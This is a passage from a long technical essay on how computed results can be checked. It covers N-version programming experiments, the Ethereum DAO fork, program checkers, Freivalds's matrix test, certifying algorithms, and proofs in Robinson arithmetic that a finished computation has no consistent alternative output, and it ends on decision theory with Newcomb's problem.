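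Four programmers introduced an error by comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This method is correct in exact arithmetic, but the programs rounded their numbers before comparing them, which changed the answer for some pairs of angles. Other programmers, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, measured the angle at one of the points but forgot that the points are in line if the angle is either 0 or 180 degrees. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

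Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong, so the programmers could make the same mistakes without copying from one another. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved versions from both universities.

### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis, who had developed N-version programming at UCLA, disputed that Knight and Leveson had tested it. He wrote that they had measured "their casual programming process and their classroom programmers" and had not followed the isolation and documentation rules that the method requires. Others from his group objected that there were too few acceptance tests and that the program was too small.

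Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had isolated their programmers in the same way as the UCLA group, and that some of the students were 3,000 miles apart. Their programs were more reliable than those from the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. The UCLA study that supposedly contradicted theirs had six versions and 1,000 test inputs, and its published papers included no test for independence.

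The best evidence against Avizienis's explanation is a later NASA experiment, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Four universities produced 20 versions using a method close to UCLA's, and one of Avizienis's former students took part. According to Knight and Leveson, the NASA group also found that the versions did not fail independently.

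The two sides disagreed partly because they had different claims in mind. Avizienis had conjectured that separate programming would greatly reduce the number of identical faults. Knight and Leveson refuted the much stronger claim that separately written versions fail independently. Their own figures show that voting helped. On average, a single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and a majority vote among three versions failed on about 40. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one.

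Another objection was that two versions can fail on the same input without giving the same wrong answer. If the correct answer is 7336 and two programs return 7345 and 12, a voter will detect the mismatch. The objection matters less in Knight and Leveson's experiment because each of the 241 results was either true or false, so two programs that both got a result wrong must have given the same wrong answer. When Knight and Leveson repeated the vote separately for each result, they got the same outcome as before.

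They also argued that the UCLA method made the versions more alike. The 64-page UCLA specification prescribed algorithms, and the voter compared intermediate values as well as final outputs. The voter can compare an intermediate value only if every version computes it. For example, it could not have used 30 to compare the two programs for the greatest common divisor. Comparing more steps can reveal an error sooner, but it leaves programmers less freedom to use different methods.

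Later work has mostly supported this mixed verdict. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini conclude that using different versions brings some gain in reliability, but that nobody can assume the versions fail independently, and the gain for a particular system is hard to estimate. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment could justify assuming independence for the most critical software, because regulators may require fewer than one failure in a billion hours of operation, or about 114,000 years.

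For a long time, only such systems used the method because writing several versions was expensive. Language models can now write programs cheaply, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions again. Voting among the versions will help only to the extent that their mistakes differ, and a model that writes all of them is an obvious common source of mistakes.

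Babbage was therefore too confident. Two programs that agree have probably not suffered different accidents, but they may share an error. Even agreement among 27 programs doesn't prove that their result is correct. To show that, someone has to argue from the specification to the result, and trust the specification too.

### Ethereum and the DAO

Ethereum, a digital money system, takes recomputation further than any of these schemes. Thousands of computers, called *nodes*, keep copies of its record of who owns what. The record is a series of *blocks*, each of which lists new transactions and includes a fingerprint of all the balances and other data that should result. Nodes that fully check the record carry out each block's transactions themselves, compute the fingerprint and reject the block if theirs is different.

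If someone used a debugger to add a million ether, Ethereum's currency, to an account on one node, the other nodes would still compute the old balance and reject any payment that depended on the added ether.

In 2016, a group of developers launched an investment fund called The DAO as a program on Ethereum. The program mistakenly paid out money before it reduced the recipient's balance. In June, an attacker used this to request the same money repeatedly before the balance was updated, and moved about 3.6 million ether out of the fund. The nodes ran several independently written versions of the Ethereum software, but no check failed because every version correctly executed the same faulty program.

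Many users wanted the money back. The developers released software with a new rule that took effect at block 1,920,000 on 20 July 2016. At that block, each node running the new software moved the ether of The DAO and its offshoots, including the one that held the attacker's ether, to a program from which the investors could withdraw it. The rule changed the balances directly, without transactions signed by the owners of those accounts.

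Nodes that adopted the rule all overwrote the balances in the same way at the same block, so their fingerprints matched and their later blocks all built on the new balances. Nodes that kept the old software computed different balances from the same history, so they rejected that block and continued with their own. Their chain still exists as Ethereum Classic.

The old rules still give the same result for the old transactions after the fork. Anyone can run the original software on the record up to the fork and find the 3.6 million ether in the attacker's offshoot of the fund. The nodes that moved the ether computed a different function from the one in the original software.

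## How one false value conflicts with many true ones

Ethereum nodes check each block by running its transactions again. Repeating a calculation in full works for any program that finishes, but there is often a faster check, because a wrong output breaks some relation that the right one would satisfy. For example, finding the factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but one multiplication is enough to check that they are 89 and 97. Checksums can also check a matrix product without repeating the full calculation, but some wrong products always pass.

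### Program checkers

Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, put such checks on a general footing. Take a program P that someone wrote to compute a certain function. A *program checker* for that function receives P, an input x and a whole number k. It may run P on x and on other inputs, and it outputs either CORRECT or BUGGY. Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, quote Blum's original definition, which has two requirements for every P that always halts:

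- If P is right on every input, the checker outputs CORRECT with probability at least $1 - 1/2^k$.
- If P is wrong on x, the checker outputs BUGGY with probability at least $1 - 1/2^k$.

With k = 10, the probability that the checker errs is at most 1 in 1,024. This probability comes from the checker's own random choices, so the guarantee holds even if an opponent wrote P and picked x.

If P is right on x but wrong on some other input, the definition allows either output. So BUGGY means only that P has a bug somewhere, and CORRECT is evidence only that P is right on x.

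A checker could meet both requirements by computing the function itself with a program known to be correct. Kompella and Adleman call this the trivial checker. To exclude it, they require the checker to run much faster than any program for the function, not counting the time P takes to answer. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, gives another reason for a similar requirement. A second program for the same function may share P's mistakes, as Knight and Leveson found, but a test too fast to compute the function must be doing something different from P.

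### Freivalds's test for matrix products

In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test for matrix products that is fast in this sense and doesn't run P again. Suppose P received the matrices A and B and returned C. The test draws a column r of random 0s and 1s, computes Br and then A(Br), and compares the result with Cr. If C is AB, the two columns are equal for every r. The test only multiplies matrices by single columns, which takes far less work than multiplying two matrices.

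The previous section had a false product that passed all the checksum tests:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}22&19\\40&53\end{pmatrix}$$

There are four possible columns r, and two of them expose it:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (22, 40) | exposed |
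| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (19, 53) | exposed |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 93) | passes |

Choosing r = (1, 1) adds up each row of C. This repeats the row-total checksum test, which this C passes again.

For any wrong product, at least half of the possible columns expose the error. To see why, let D be AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry, say d, in row i and column j. Entry i of Dr is then

$$d\,r_j + (\text{terms that do not involve } r_j)$$

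Suppose we have drawn every entry of r except $r_j$. The other terms then have a fixed total, so changing $r_j$ from 0 to 1 changes the sum by d. The sum therefore can't be zero for both values of $r_j$, so at least one of these two equally likely values makes A(Br) differ from Cr.

Each independent draw at least halves the chance of missing a wrong product, so twenty draws bring it below one in a million. The usual method of multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications of single numbers. Each draw takes at most three million, so twenty take at most sixty million. If the arithmetic is exact, the test never rejects a correct product.

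The check should draw r after C is fixed, because someone who knew that r would always be (1, 1) could overwrite the product with the C above and pass every time. If r is still unknown when C is chosen, no false product has better than an even chance of passing a draw.

### One wrong entry in a table

Freivalds's test uses only A, B and the output. Other checks compare an output with what the same program returns for other inputs. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld developed one such method, which Warmbrand's guide explains. A table of seven numbers is enough to show how it works.

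Let f(x) be 3x modulo 7, for x from 0 to 6. All sums and differences in this example are also modulo 7, so 5 + 4 is 2. We store the values of f in a table T, then overwrite the entry for 2, changing it from 6 to 5.

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 0 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| T(x) | 0 | 3 | **5** | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Since 3x + 3y = 3(x + y), the function obeys the rule f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y). The *linearity test* checks whether the table obeys the same rule by picking x and y at random and comparing T(x) + T(y) with T(x + y). Running the test doesn't require knowing that f multiplies by 3.

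The rule now fails for 16 of the 49 ordered pairs of x and y. A pair can fail only if x, y or x + y is 2. With x = 2, the rule fails when y is 1, 3, 4, 5 or 6, and exchanging x and y gives five more failures. Another five failing pairs have a sum of 2: (1, 1), (3, 6), (6, 3), (4, 5) and (5, 4). The last failure is (2, 2), where 5 + 5 gives 3 but T(4) is 5. The pairs (0, 2) and (2, 0) also use the wrong entry, but they pass because they only compare it with itself.

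*Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*, by Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues, studies how the share of pairs that fail is related to the smallest share of entries we would have to change to make the table obey the rule everywhere. Here the first is 16/49, or about 33%, and the second is 1/7, or about 14%. The linearity test measures failing pairs, but a user wants to know about wrong entries, so the test is useful only if a table with many wrong entries must also have many failing pairs.

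A single wrong entry in a large table is hard to find by testing random pairs. If we replace 7 with a larger prime p and again corrupt the entry for 2, the rule fails for 3p − 5 of the p² pairs, or about 0.3% of them when p = 1,009. If we want to use the entry for 2, it is much easier to check that entry specifically.

### Recovering the original value

The rule also gives other ways to compute f(2), because f(2) = f(2 + r) − f(r) for every r. We can apply this formula to the damaged table:

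| r | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T(2 + r) | 5 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| T(r) | 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Difference | 5 | **6** | 0 | **6** | **6** | **6** | **6** |

The calculation returns the original 6 for five of the seven values of r. For the other two, it uses the incorrect entry, either directly (r = 0) or by subtracting it (r = 2). A *self-corrector* repeats this calculation for several random values of r and returns the most common answer.

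Here we can use the rest of the table to tell which value is wrong, whereas an alarm in the adding program showed only that two sums differed. The 5 in the table conflicts with the result for every r except 0, and five of those six results are 6.

This works for any input, including one on which a program is always wrong, as long as the program is right on most others. Warmbrand gives the example of a program that is right on four-fifths of inputs. Each calculation uses two outputs, each with at most a one-in-five chance of being wrong, so on average at least three-fifths of the calculations are right. With enough repetitions, the most common answer is almost certainly correct. With other suitable rules, the method also corrects programs that multiply whole numbers or matrices.

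### Changing the table without breaking the rule

Suppose we want T(2) to be 5 and also want the table to obey the rule for all 49 pairs. T(1) + T(1) must then be 5, so T(1) has to be 6, since no other number from 0 to 6 gives 5 when doubled modulo 7. T(3) must be T(1) + T(2), which is 4. Continuing in this way fixes every entry:

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
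| Original | 0 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| New | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The new table is 6x modulo 7. It is the only table that has 5 in this place and obeys the rule, so it is also the nearest such table to the original. Yet it differs from the original at all six nonzero inputs, so changing one value while keeping the rule meant changing five others.

Neither the linearity test nor the self-corrector can expose this overwrite, because every r now gives 5 for the entry at 2. Both depend on the rule that the output for a sum is the sum of the outputs, which 6x satisfies just as well as 3x does. The testers that Warmbrand describes therefore usually add a *neighbour test*, which compares the outputs for x and x + 1. For our function, the second should be 3 more than the first. In the table for 6x it is always 6 more, so the new table fails at all seven inputs. Only the original table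 passes both tests everywhere, so applying both in full would expose any overwrite that puts 5 in the entry for 2.

Sometimes the linearity rule alone excludes a value. Let f(x) be 3x modulo 8 instead, so that f(2) is still 6. The entry for 2 must be twice the entry for 1, and doubling a number modulo 8 always gives an even number. A table that obeys the rule therefore cannot have 5 as its entry for 2, however many other entries we change.

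Kompella and Adleman's checker relies on a similar rule for powers. The RSA encryption method computes $a^b$ modulo m for very large b, and the results satisfy

$$a^b \cdot a^r = a^{b+r} \pmod m$$

A program that always returned 0 would satisfy this rule, since 0 times 0 is 0. The checker therefore also tests whether the program returns 1 for $a^0$ and a for $a^1$. Before using the rule on the output in question, it tests the program on random inputs to make sure most of the other outputs are right. The fastest method Kompella and Adleman knew for computing such a power needs a number of multiplications roughly proportional to the number of digits in b. Their checker needs a number that grows only with the logarithms of the digit counts of b and m.

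### Answers that come with evidence

Checkers like these test an ordinary program's output from outside. *Certifying algorithms* instead return each answer with a *witness*, a piece of evidence that makes the answer easy to check. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys these algorithms.

The greatest common divisor is a good example. When we overwrote y with 31 partway through the subtraction program, it returned 1 for 18 and 48, and nothing about the 1 looked suspicious. A certifying version returns the divisor g together with two whole numbers u and v such that

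$$18u + 48v = g$$

For the correct answer, 6, it can return u = 3 and v = −1, since 54 − 48 = 6. The checker tests this equation and also tests whether 6 divides both 18 and 48. Together these tests prove the answer, because any number that divides both 18 and 48 also divides 18u + 48v, which equals 6, and so can't be larger than 6.

If we overwrite the answer with 1, the new value still divides both numbers, but no u and v will satisfy the equation, because 18u + 48v is always a multiple of 6. If we overwrite it with 12, u = −2 and v = 1 satisfy the equation, but 12 doesn't divide 18.

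Witnesses are especially useful when the answer is just yes or no. Suppose a program has to decide whether we can colour the points of a network red or green so that every line joins a red point to a green one. If the answer is yes, the colouring is the witness. If it is no, the program can return a closed loop with an odd number of lines, because the colours would have to alternate around the loop and the last line would then join two points of the same colour. The user has to understand this argument, but doesn't have to know how the program found the loop or that every network without a colouring contains one.

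McConnell and colleagues trace their interest in the method to a bug in LEDA, a software library. One of its programs tested whether a network could be drawn on a flat surface without crossing lines. In 1993, a researcher sent the developers a network for which the program had answered no, along with a drawing of it without crossings. The developers took several days to find the bug. They later changed the program so that it gave a witness for either answer.

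In slides also titled *Certifying Algorithms*, Mehlhorn lists the requirements for a witness. For input x and output y, a witness that the checker accepts must exist if and only if y is the correct output for x. It must be trivial to check whether a witness is acceptable, and easy to prove that an acceptable witness guarantees that y is correct.

The first of these conditions makes overwriting an answer much harder than overwriting a file and its checksum together. Someone who changes the answer from 6 to 1 can't compute a matching witness, because there isn't one. To get the false answer accepted, they would also have to change the input or tamper with the checker. A damaged witness makes the checker reject an answer that may be correct.

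By 2010, McConnell and colleagues knew of more than a hundred certifying algorithms. *Certifying Software Verification* (Beyer, 2025) applies the idea to tools that verify other programs. McConnell and colleagues also prove that any deterministic program can return a weaker kind of witness without becoming much slower, given a formal proof that the program is correct. They admit the construction is artificial. Someone who has such a proof has already done most of the work that a witness was supposed to save.

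### When there is no cheap check

For some questions, one answer is much easier to confirm than the other. Suppose we ask whether some of the numbers 14, 23, 38, 52 and 71 add up to a given total. For 104 the answer is yes, and we can confirm it quickly by adding 14, 38 and 52. For 100 the answer is no, but the obvious way to confirm this is to go through the combinations. A long list of large numbers has far too many combinations to go through, and nobody has found a kind of evidence for "no" that is always short.

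*Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000) gets round this by showing that every computation has a short certificate of correctness, given either an unproven assumption about which problems are hard or an idealised random function that everyone can consult. The guarantee is weaker than Mehlhorn's because certificates for false answers may exist, although finding one would take an impractical amount of computing. If they do exist, a consistent overwrite is possible in principle, but nobody could expect to carry it out.

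A table may also have no rule that connects its entries. Of the 823,543 ways to fill a seven-entry table with numbers from 0 to 6, only seven satisfy the linearity rule. Fixing the entry for 2 at 5 leaves 117,649 possible tables, only one of which satisfies the rule.

Between these extremes, the looser the rule, the fewer entries have to change. Suppose the entries only have to fit a formula of the form $ax^2 + bx + c$ modulo 7. We can then put 5 in the entry for 2 and keep two of the original entries, so five have to change in all. Each further power of x we allow lets us keep one more. Once we allow powers up to $x^6$, the formula can produce any table, so we can change the 6 to 5 and leave everything else alone.

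If someone filled the table by rolling a seven-sided die, no entry is evidence about any other, so overwriting one creates no conflict within the table. Only a record of the rolls could reveal the change. If a program produced the entries, we can run it again on the same input and compare the result with the table, even if the entries look irregular.

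## Why the result of a finished computation has no consistent alternative

Running a program again shows what it returns on a given input. A record of the run can also serve as a proof, from a few simple axioms about whole numbers, that the program returns that value. Any claim that it returns something else on that input therefore contradicts those axioms.

### From a record to a proof

The subtraction program for greatest common divisors goes through these pairs when it starts with 18 and 48:

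$$(18,48)\to(18,30)\to(18,12)\to(6,12)\to(6,6)$$

We can check this record without trusting the machine that produced it. The first pair is the input. The second pair is right because 18 is less than 48 and 18 + 30 = 48. We can check the other steps in the same way. The numbers in the last pair are equal, so the program stops and returns 6. Each check depends on a simple fact about a sum or about which of two numbers is larger.

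Other programs also leave records that we can check this way. In *On Computable Numbers*, the 1936 paper that introduced the Turing machine, Alan Turing used the term "complete configuration" for the symbols on the tape, the machine's position and its internal state at one stage. He called the changes between successive configurations "moves". To check a record, we go through the configurations in order and see whether the machine's rules allow each move.

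Formulas of arithmetic can mention numbers but not lists, so we have to express the record as numbers. Kurt Gödel found a way to encode a list of any length in just two numbers, c and m. Counting from 0, entry i of the list is

$$\mathrm{rem}(c,\; 1+(i+1)m)$$

where rem stands for the remainder, as before. For example, on the inputs 2 and 4 the subtraction program goes from (2, 4) to (2, 2), so the record is the list 2, 4, 2, 2. The numbers c = 188,554 and m = 12 encode it, because dividing 188,554 by 13, 25, 37 and 49 leaves remainders of 2, 4, 2 and 2.

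Jeřábek's *Mathematical Logic* (2026) proves that every finite list has such an encoding, and uses the encoding to build a formula stating that a Turing machine accepts a given input. For our program, the corresponding formula means that there is a list of pairs that starts with (18, 48) and ends with (6, 6), where each pair follows from the previous one by the program's rules.

### What Robinson arithmetic proves

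*Robinson arithmetic*, or Q, is a very weak theory of the whole numbers. It has a symbol for 0 and a symbol S for "the next number", or *successor*, so 3 is S(S(S(0))). Jeřábek gives it eight axioms, which hold for all x and y:

| | Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 | if S(x) = S(y), then x = y | different numbers have different successors |
| Q2 | S(x) ≠ 0 | 0 is not a successor |
| Q3 | if x ≠ 0, then x = S(y) for some y | every other number is a successor |
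| Q4 | x + 0 = x | how to add 0 |
| Q5 | x + S(y) = S(x + y) | how to add a successor |
| Q6 | x · 0 = 0 | how to multiply by 0 |
| Q7 | x · S(y) = x · y + x | how to multiply by a successor |
| Q8 | x ≤ y exactly when z + x = y for some z | what "at most" means |

Q has no principle of *induction*, which says that a property holds for all numbers if it holds for 0 and for the successor of every number that has it. Q can't even prove that 0 + x = x for every x, or that x + y always equals y + x. Adding induction to Q gives the much stronger *Peano arithmetic*.

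But Q proves every correct sum of particular numbers. For 2 + 2, we use Q5 twice and Q4 once:

$$2+2=S(2+1)=S(S(2+0))=S(S(2))=4$$

To calculate 6288 + 1048 in Q, we use Q5 1,048 times and Q4 once, which is the slow method of starting at 6288 and counting up. Our adding program compared a + b with b + a. Q doesn't prove that these are equal for all a and b, but it does prove that 6288 + 1048 and 1048 + 6288 are both 7336.

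Q proves every true *Σ₁ statement*, a general result called *Σ₁-completeness*. A Σ₁ statement consists of "there are numbers such that" followed by a *bounded* statement, which is a statement of arithmetic in which each "for every number" and "there is a number" covers only numbers up to some limit. "This program halts on this input and returns 6" is a Σ₁ statement because it is true exactly when there are numbers encoding a suitable record, and checking a proposed record is a bounded task. So whenever a program halts with a certain output, Q proves that it does.

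The proof in the Open Logic Project's *Σ1 completeness*, part of an open-source logic textbook, starts with equations and inequalities between particular numbers. Q proves every true one and refutes every false one, so it also settles any combination of them with "and", "or" and "not". A statement about every number below 5 amounts to five statements, about 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, because Q proves that there are no other numbers below 5. In this way Q settles every bounded statement. If a statement of the form "there is a number such that..." is true, some particular number makes it true. Q proves the bounded statement about that number, and the existence claim follows.

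Q proves every true Σ₁ statement but doesn't refute every false one. If no number makes a statement true, we could check 0, 1, 2 and so on forever without refuting it.

Jeřábek points out that the argument uses only three kinds of facts from Q: the correct sums and products of particular numbers, that different numbers are unequal, and the list of numbers up to each limit. A theory with only these facts as axioms would prove the same Σ₁ statements.

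### Excluding every other output

A proof that the program returns 6 does not by itself rule out a proof that it also returns 12. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives the example of the formula "x = x and y = y", which any theory proves for every pair of input and output, correct or incorrect. A formula *represents* a function in Q only if Q also proves, for each input, that nothing except the correct output satisfies the formula.

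The obvious formula, "some record of the run ends in y", might not meet this condition. Q is so weak that its axioms also hold in structures with extra elements beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, and such an element might pass for the code of a record with a different ending. Jeřábek sets the repair as an exercise, with a hint to compare the numbers that encode the records. We require that no smaller number encodes a record with a different output. (A pair such as c and m can itself be encoded as one number.)

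Suppose w encodes the true record, which ends in 6, and someone claims that v encodes a record that ends in 12. Q proves that every number is either at most w or at least w. If v is at most w, it is one of 0, 1, 2, ..., w, and Q proves, case by case, that none of these encodes a record that ends in 12. If v is larger than w, then w is a smaller number that encodes a record with a different output, so v doesn't qualify.

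If a formula represents a function in Q, adding a false output of that function to Q as an axiom leads to a contradiction. The argument appears in the Open Logic Project's *Functions Representable in Q are Computable*. Suppose we add the axiom that the greatest common divisor program returns 12 for 18 and 48. Q proves that only 6 satisfies the formula for those inputs, so it follows that 12 = 6, but Q also proves that 12 and 6 are different.

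A *model* of a theory is a structure in which all the theory's axioms are true. The ordinary whole numbers are the *standard model* of Q, and models with extra elements are *nonstandard*. Jeřábek describes one with a single extra element, ∞, which is its own successor. Any sum that includes ∞ is ∞, so ∞ + 1 = ∞, yet all eight axioms hold. In this model, 6288 + 1048 is still 7336, because Q proves it and whatever Q proves is true in all its models. Q together with the false output proves a contradiction. No structure can make a statement and its negation both true, so the false output is not true in any model of Q.

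### From 7345 to 0 = 9

For the sum, we can derive the contradiction directly from the axioms. Suppose we add 6288 + 1048 = 7345 to Q. Q already proves that 6288 + 1048 = 7336, so 7336 = 7345. By Q1, we can remove one successor from each side. Doing this 7,336 times gives

$$7336=7345,\quad 7335=7344,\quad \ldots,\quad 1=10,\quad 0=9$$

9 is the successor of 8, and by Q2 no successor is 0, so 9 cannot equal 0. Any other false result leads to a similar contradiction. For example, 7000 gives 336 = 0, and 7337 gives 0 = 1.

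Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic a deterministic algorithm would violate if it returned something other than its actual output. For our sum, this derivation narrows the answer to Q1, Q2, Q4, Q5 and the ordinary logical rules it uses. Anyone who wants to keep 7345 has to give up at least one of them, and the derivation gives no reason to choose one over another. Giving up Q5 would change what addition is, while giving up Q1 or Q2 would change which numbers there are.

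### Everything follows from a contradiction

In classical logic, we can derive any statement R from a statement P and its negation. Since P is true, "P or R" is true. Since P is also false, the truth of "P or R" must come from R. Logicians call this the *principle of explosion*. Here P is 0 = 9, and R could be 2 + 2 = 5. It could equally be 2 + 2 ≠ 5, so the enlarged theory proves both. (Some non-classical logics block this derivation by rejecting one of its steps.)

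Q therefore proves, without any extra axiom, "if 6288 + 1048 = 7345, then R" for every R. These implications are correct in classical logic, where an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, but we can't use them to work out what would follow if the sum were different.

Soares and Fallenstein show how evaluating choices by searching for proofs can mislead. In their example, the choices High, Med and Low have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and a program always returns Low. Peano arithmetic proves that this program does not return Med, so it also proves "if the program returns Med, the payoff is 3". A search for the implication with the best payoff may therefore select Med, even though Med's payoff is 2.

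### Arithmetic modulo 9

The equation 6288 + 1048 = 7345 is true in arithmetic modulo 9, where the only numbers are 0 to 8 and the successor of 8 is 0. Both sides equal 1, so the remainder check in the adding program did not detect the error in 7345.

The integers modulo 9 satisfy every axiom of Q except Q2. Different numbers have different successors, and the rules for addition and multiplication hold. Under Q8 every number is "at most" every other, but this doesn't violate the axiom. We can still derive 0 = 9, but without Q2 this is no longer a contradiction. We can't derive 0 = 1, because 0 and 1 are different modulo 9.

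Arithmetic modulo 9 makes the equation true without contradiction, but it doesn't give the sum a different result, because 7336 and 7345 are the same number in that system. It therefore doesn't help us work out what would follow if the answer had been 7345 *instead of* 7336.

The choice of 9 also depends on the particular error. To make the sum equal 7000, we would need arithmetic modulo 336 or one of its divisors. If the supposed result is 7337, which is only 1 too high, the modulus has to be 1, and then every number equals 0.

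### Statements that the axioms leave open

If a theory neither proves nor refutes a statement, we can add either the statement or its negation without contradiction. Adding the statement could cause a contradiction only if the theory already refuted it, and adding the negation could do so only if the theory already proved it.

Q neither proves nor refutes the law x + y = y + x. Q can't refute it because it is true of the ordinary whole numbers. To show that Q can't prove it, Jeřábek suggests a model with two infinite elements, p and q. Each is its own successor, and any sum whose second term is p or q equals that term, so p + q = q but q + p = p. Adding an ordinary number to p or q leaves it unchanged, and we can define multiplication so that all the axioms hold. We can therefore suppose, consistently with Q, that the order of addition matters somewhere, but not that it matters for 6288 and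 1048.

Some claims about programs are open in the same way, even in much stronger theories. Schwarz derives this from the halting problem. Suppose a theory proved only true statements of arithmetic, had axioms that a program could recognise, and settled whether each program halts on each input. We could then decide whether a given program halts on a given input by searching the theory's proofs for the answer. No procedure can decide this for every program and input, so any theory that meets the first two conditions must leave some cases open.

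Suppose a program checks the proofs of Peano arithmetic one by one and returns 12 if it finds a proof of a contradiction. Assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, the program runs forever. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that the program runs forever. We can therefore add "the program halts and returns 12" to Peano arithmetic without contradiction, although the statement is false.

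The enlarged theory still refutes the claim that the program halts within a thousand steps, or within any other particular limit, because each such claim is bounded and therefore decidable even in Q. In a model of the enlarged theory, the program halts only after a nonstandard number of steps, which is larger than every ordinary number, so nobody could watch the run finish.

If a program actually halts, the record of its computation has finite length, so Robinson arithmetic (Q) proves that it halts and what it returns. Supposing that the program runs forever or returns something else is therefore inconsistent with Q.

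### A fact that includes its own input

When we suppose that a physical variable has a different value, we can usually explain the difference by changing one of its causes. If the Paris calculator had shown 7345, a cosmic ray might have struck it or someone might have typed 6297 instead of 6288. A claim about what the display shows doesn't specify these causes, so they can vary.

The statement f(x) = y specifies both the function and the input. If we change the input from 6288 to 6297, we get 6297 + 1048 = 7345. This equation was already true, and it is consistent with 6288 + 1048 = 7336, so it is not an alternative to it. If we instead change the function to one that adds its inputs and then adds 9, it returns 7345 for 6288 and 1048, but addition still returns 7336.

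The consistent overwrites from the adding program have no direct counterpart here because the program's instructions work with many inputs, while the equation allows only one. The nearest counterpart to deleting the program's comparison is discarding an axiom or a rule of logic, which gives a different arithmetic, just as the deletion gave a different program.

### What a reasoner needs to derive the result

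A reasoner needs the program and its complete input to derive the result of a finished computation. That input includes any clock readings or random numbers the program used. Someone who knows only that a calculator in Tokyo has finished a sum can't work out what it shows.

The reasoner also needs valid rules, which the students who compared rounded cosines in Knight and Leveson's experiment lacked, but reasoners don't all need the same axioms. Every consistent theory that includes Robinson arithmetic (Q) gives the same output for a finished run, because it proves the true output and would be inconsistent if it also proved another. This holds even for Peano arithmetic with the added false axiom that a search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic halts. Two reasoners who use such theories correctly may disagree about programs that never halt, but not about the output of a finished run.

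Time can be a more serious obstacle. A program that counts down by ones from $2^{100}$ and returns 0 when it reaches 0 would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second. Checking the record of its run gives a proof at least as long as the record, which is too long to be useful. A reasoner who can use induction has a much shorter proof. The program returns 0 when it starts at 0. If it returns 0 from some number, it also returns 0 from the next number up, because its first step takes it down to the number below. It therefore returns 0 from every starting number, including $2^{100}$.

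Such shortcuts aren't always available, and a reasoner may not find one that is. As Soares and Fallenstein note, someone can know the laws of logic and a program's source code without knowing what the program outputs. A reasoner also can't always work out how long to wait. A general method for calculating a time limit for every program that halts would solve the halting problem. We could run any program up to its limit and, if it was still running, conclude that it never halts.

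### Contradictions that nobody has found

A set of assumptions is inconsistent if a contradiction follows from it, whether or not anyone has derived one. Adding the equation 6288 + 1048 = 7345 to Q immediately makes the theory inconsistent. Someone who adds it may still calculate many other sums correctly before noticing anything wrong.

The enlarged theory has no model even before anyone finds the contradiction, whereas the machine running the adding program was in a possible state throughout the delay before the alarm.

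How long it takes to find the contradiction depends on the proof. The derivation above uses the axioms 8,386 times: 1,049 times to work out the sum, 7,336 times to remove successors and once to rule out 0 = 9. Someone who follows it but stops after 5,000 uses will not reach a contradiction. But 6288 and 1048 are even and 7345 is odd, so anyone who knows that the sum of two even numbers is even can see the conflict at once. Some proposals for reasoning about impossible outputs rely on such differences and count only what a reasoner can derive within a fixed limit.

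## Supposing that a decision procedure had returned something else

To compare its options, a deterministic program has to evaluate outputs that it provably does not return. This becomes difficult when something else computes or predicts the same choice, because the comparison then depends on whether that computation or prediction would have changed too.

### Twins and predictors

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. Soares and Fallenstein use these payoffs, with the first player's listed first:

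| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the second player does. But if both players are identical deterministic programs with the same input, and both run properly, their outputs match, so the only possible outcomes are that each gets 2 or each gets 1.

*Newcomb's problem*, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, has a predictor in place of the twin. An agent can take only an opaque box, or take both it and a transparent box that contains $1,000. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. The contents are fixed before the agent chooses, so taking both boxes brings $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, whatever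 it contains. Yet people who take only the opaque box usually get $1,000,000, while people who take both usually get $1,000.

### Setting the act or setting the output

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the standard academic theory of such choices. To evaluate an option, an agent supposes that she takes it, changes whatever her act would cause, and keeps the rest as it is. Yudkowsky and Soares write this with Pearl's do-operator:

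$$\mathrm{CDT}(P,G,x)=\underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;\mathbb{E}\big(V\mid do(\mathrm{ACT}=a),\ \mathrm{OBS}=x\big)$$

P contains the agent's probabilities, G is a graph of what causes what, x is what she has observed, and V is the value of the outcome. She picks the act a that gives the highest expected value, which is the average of V weighted by probability.

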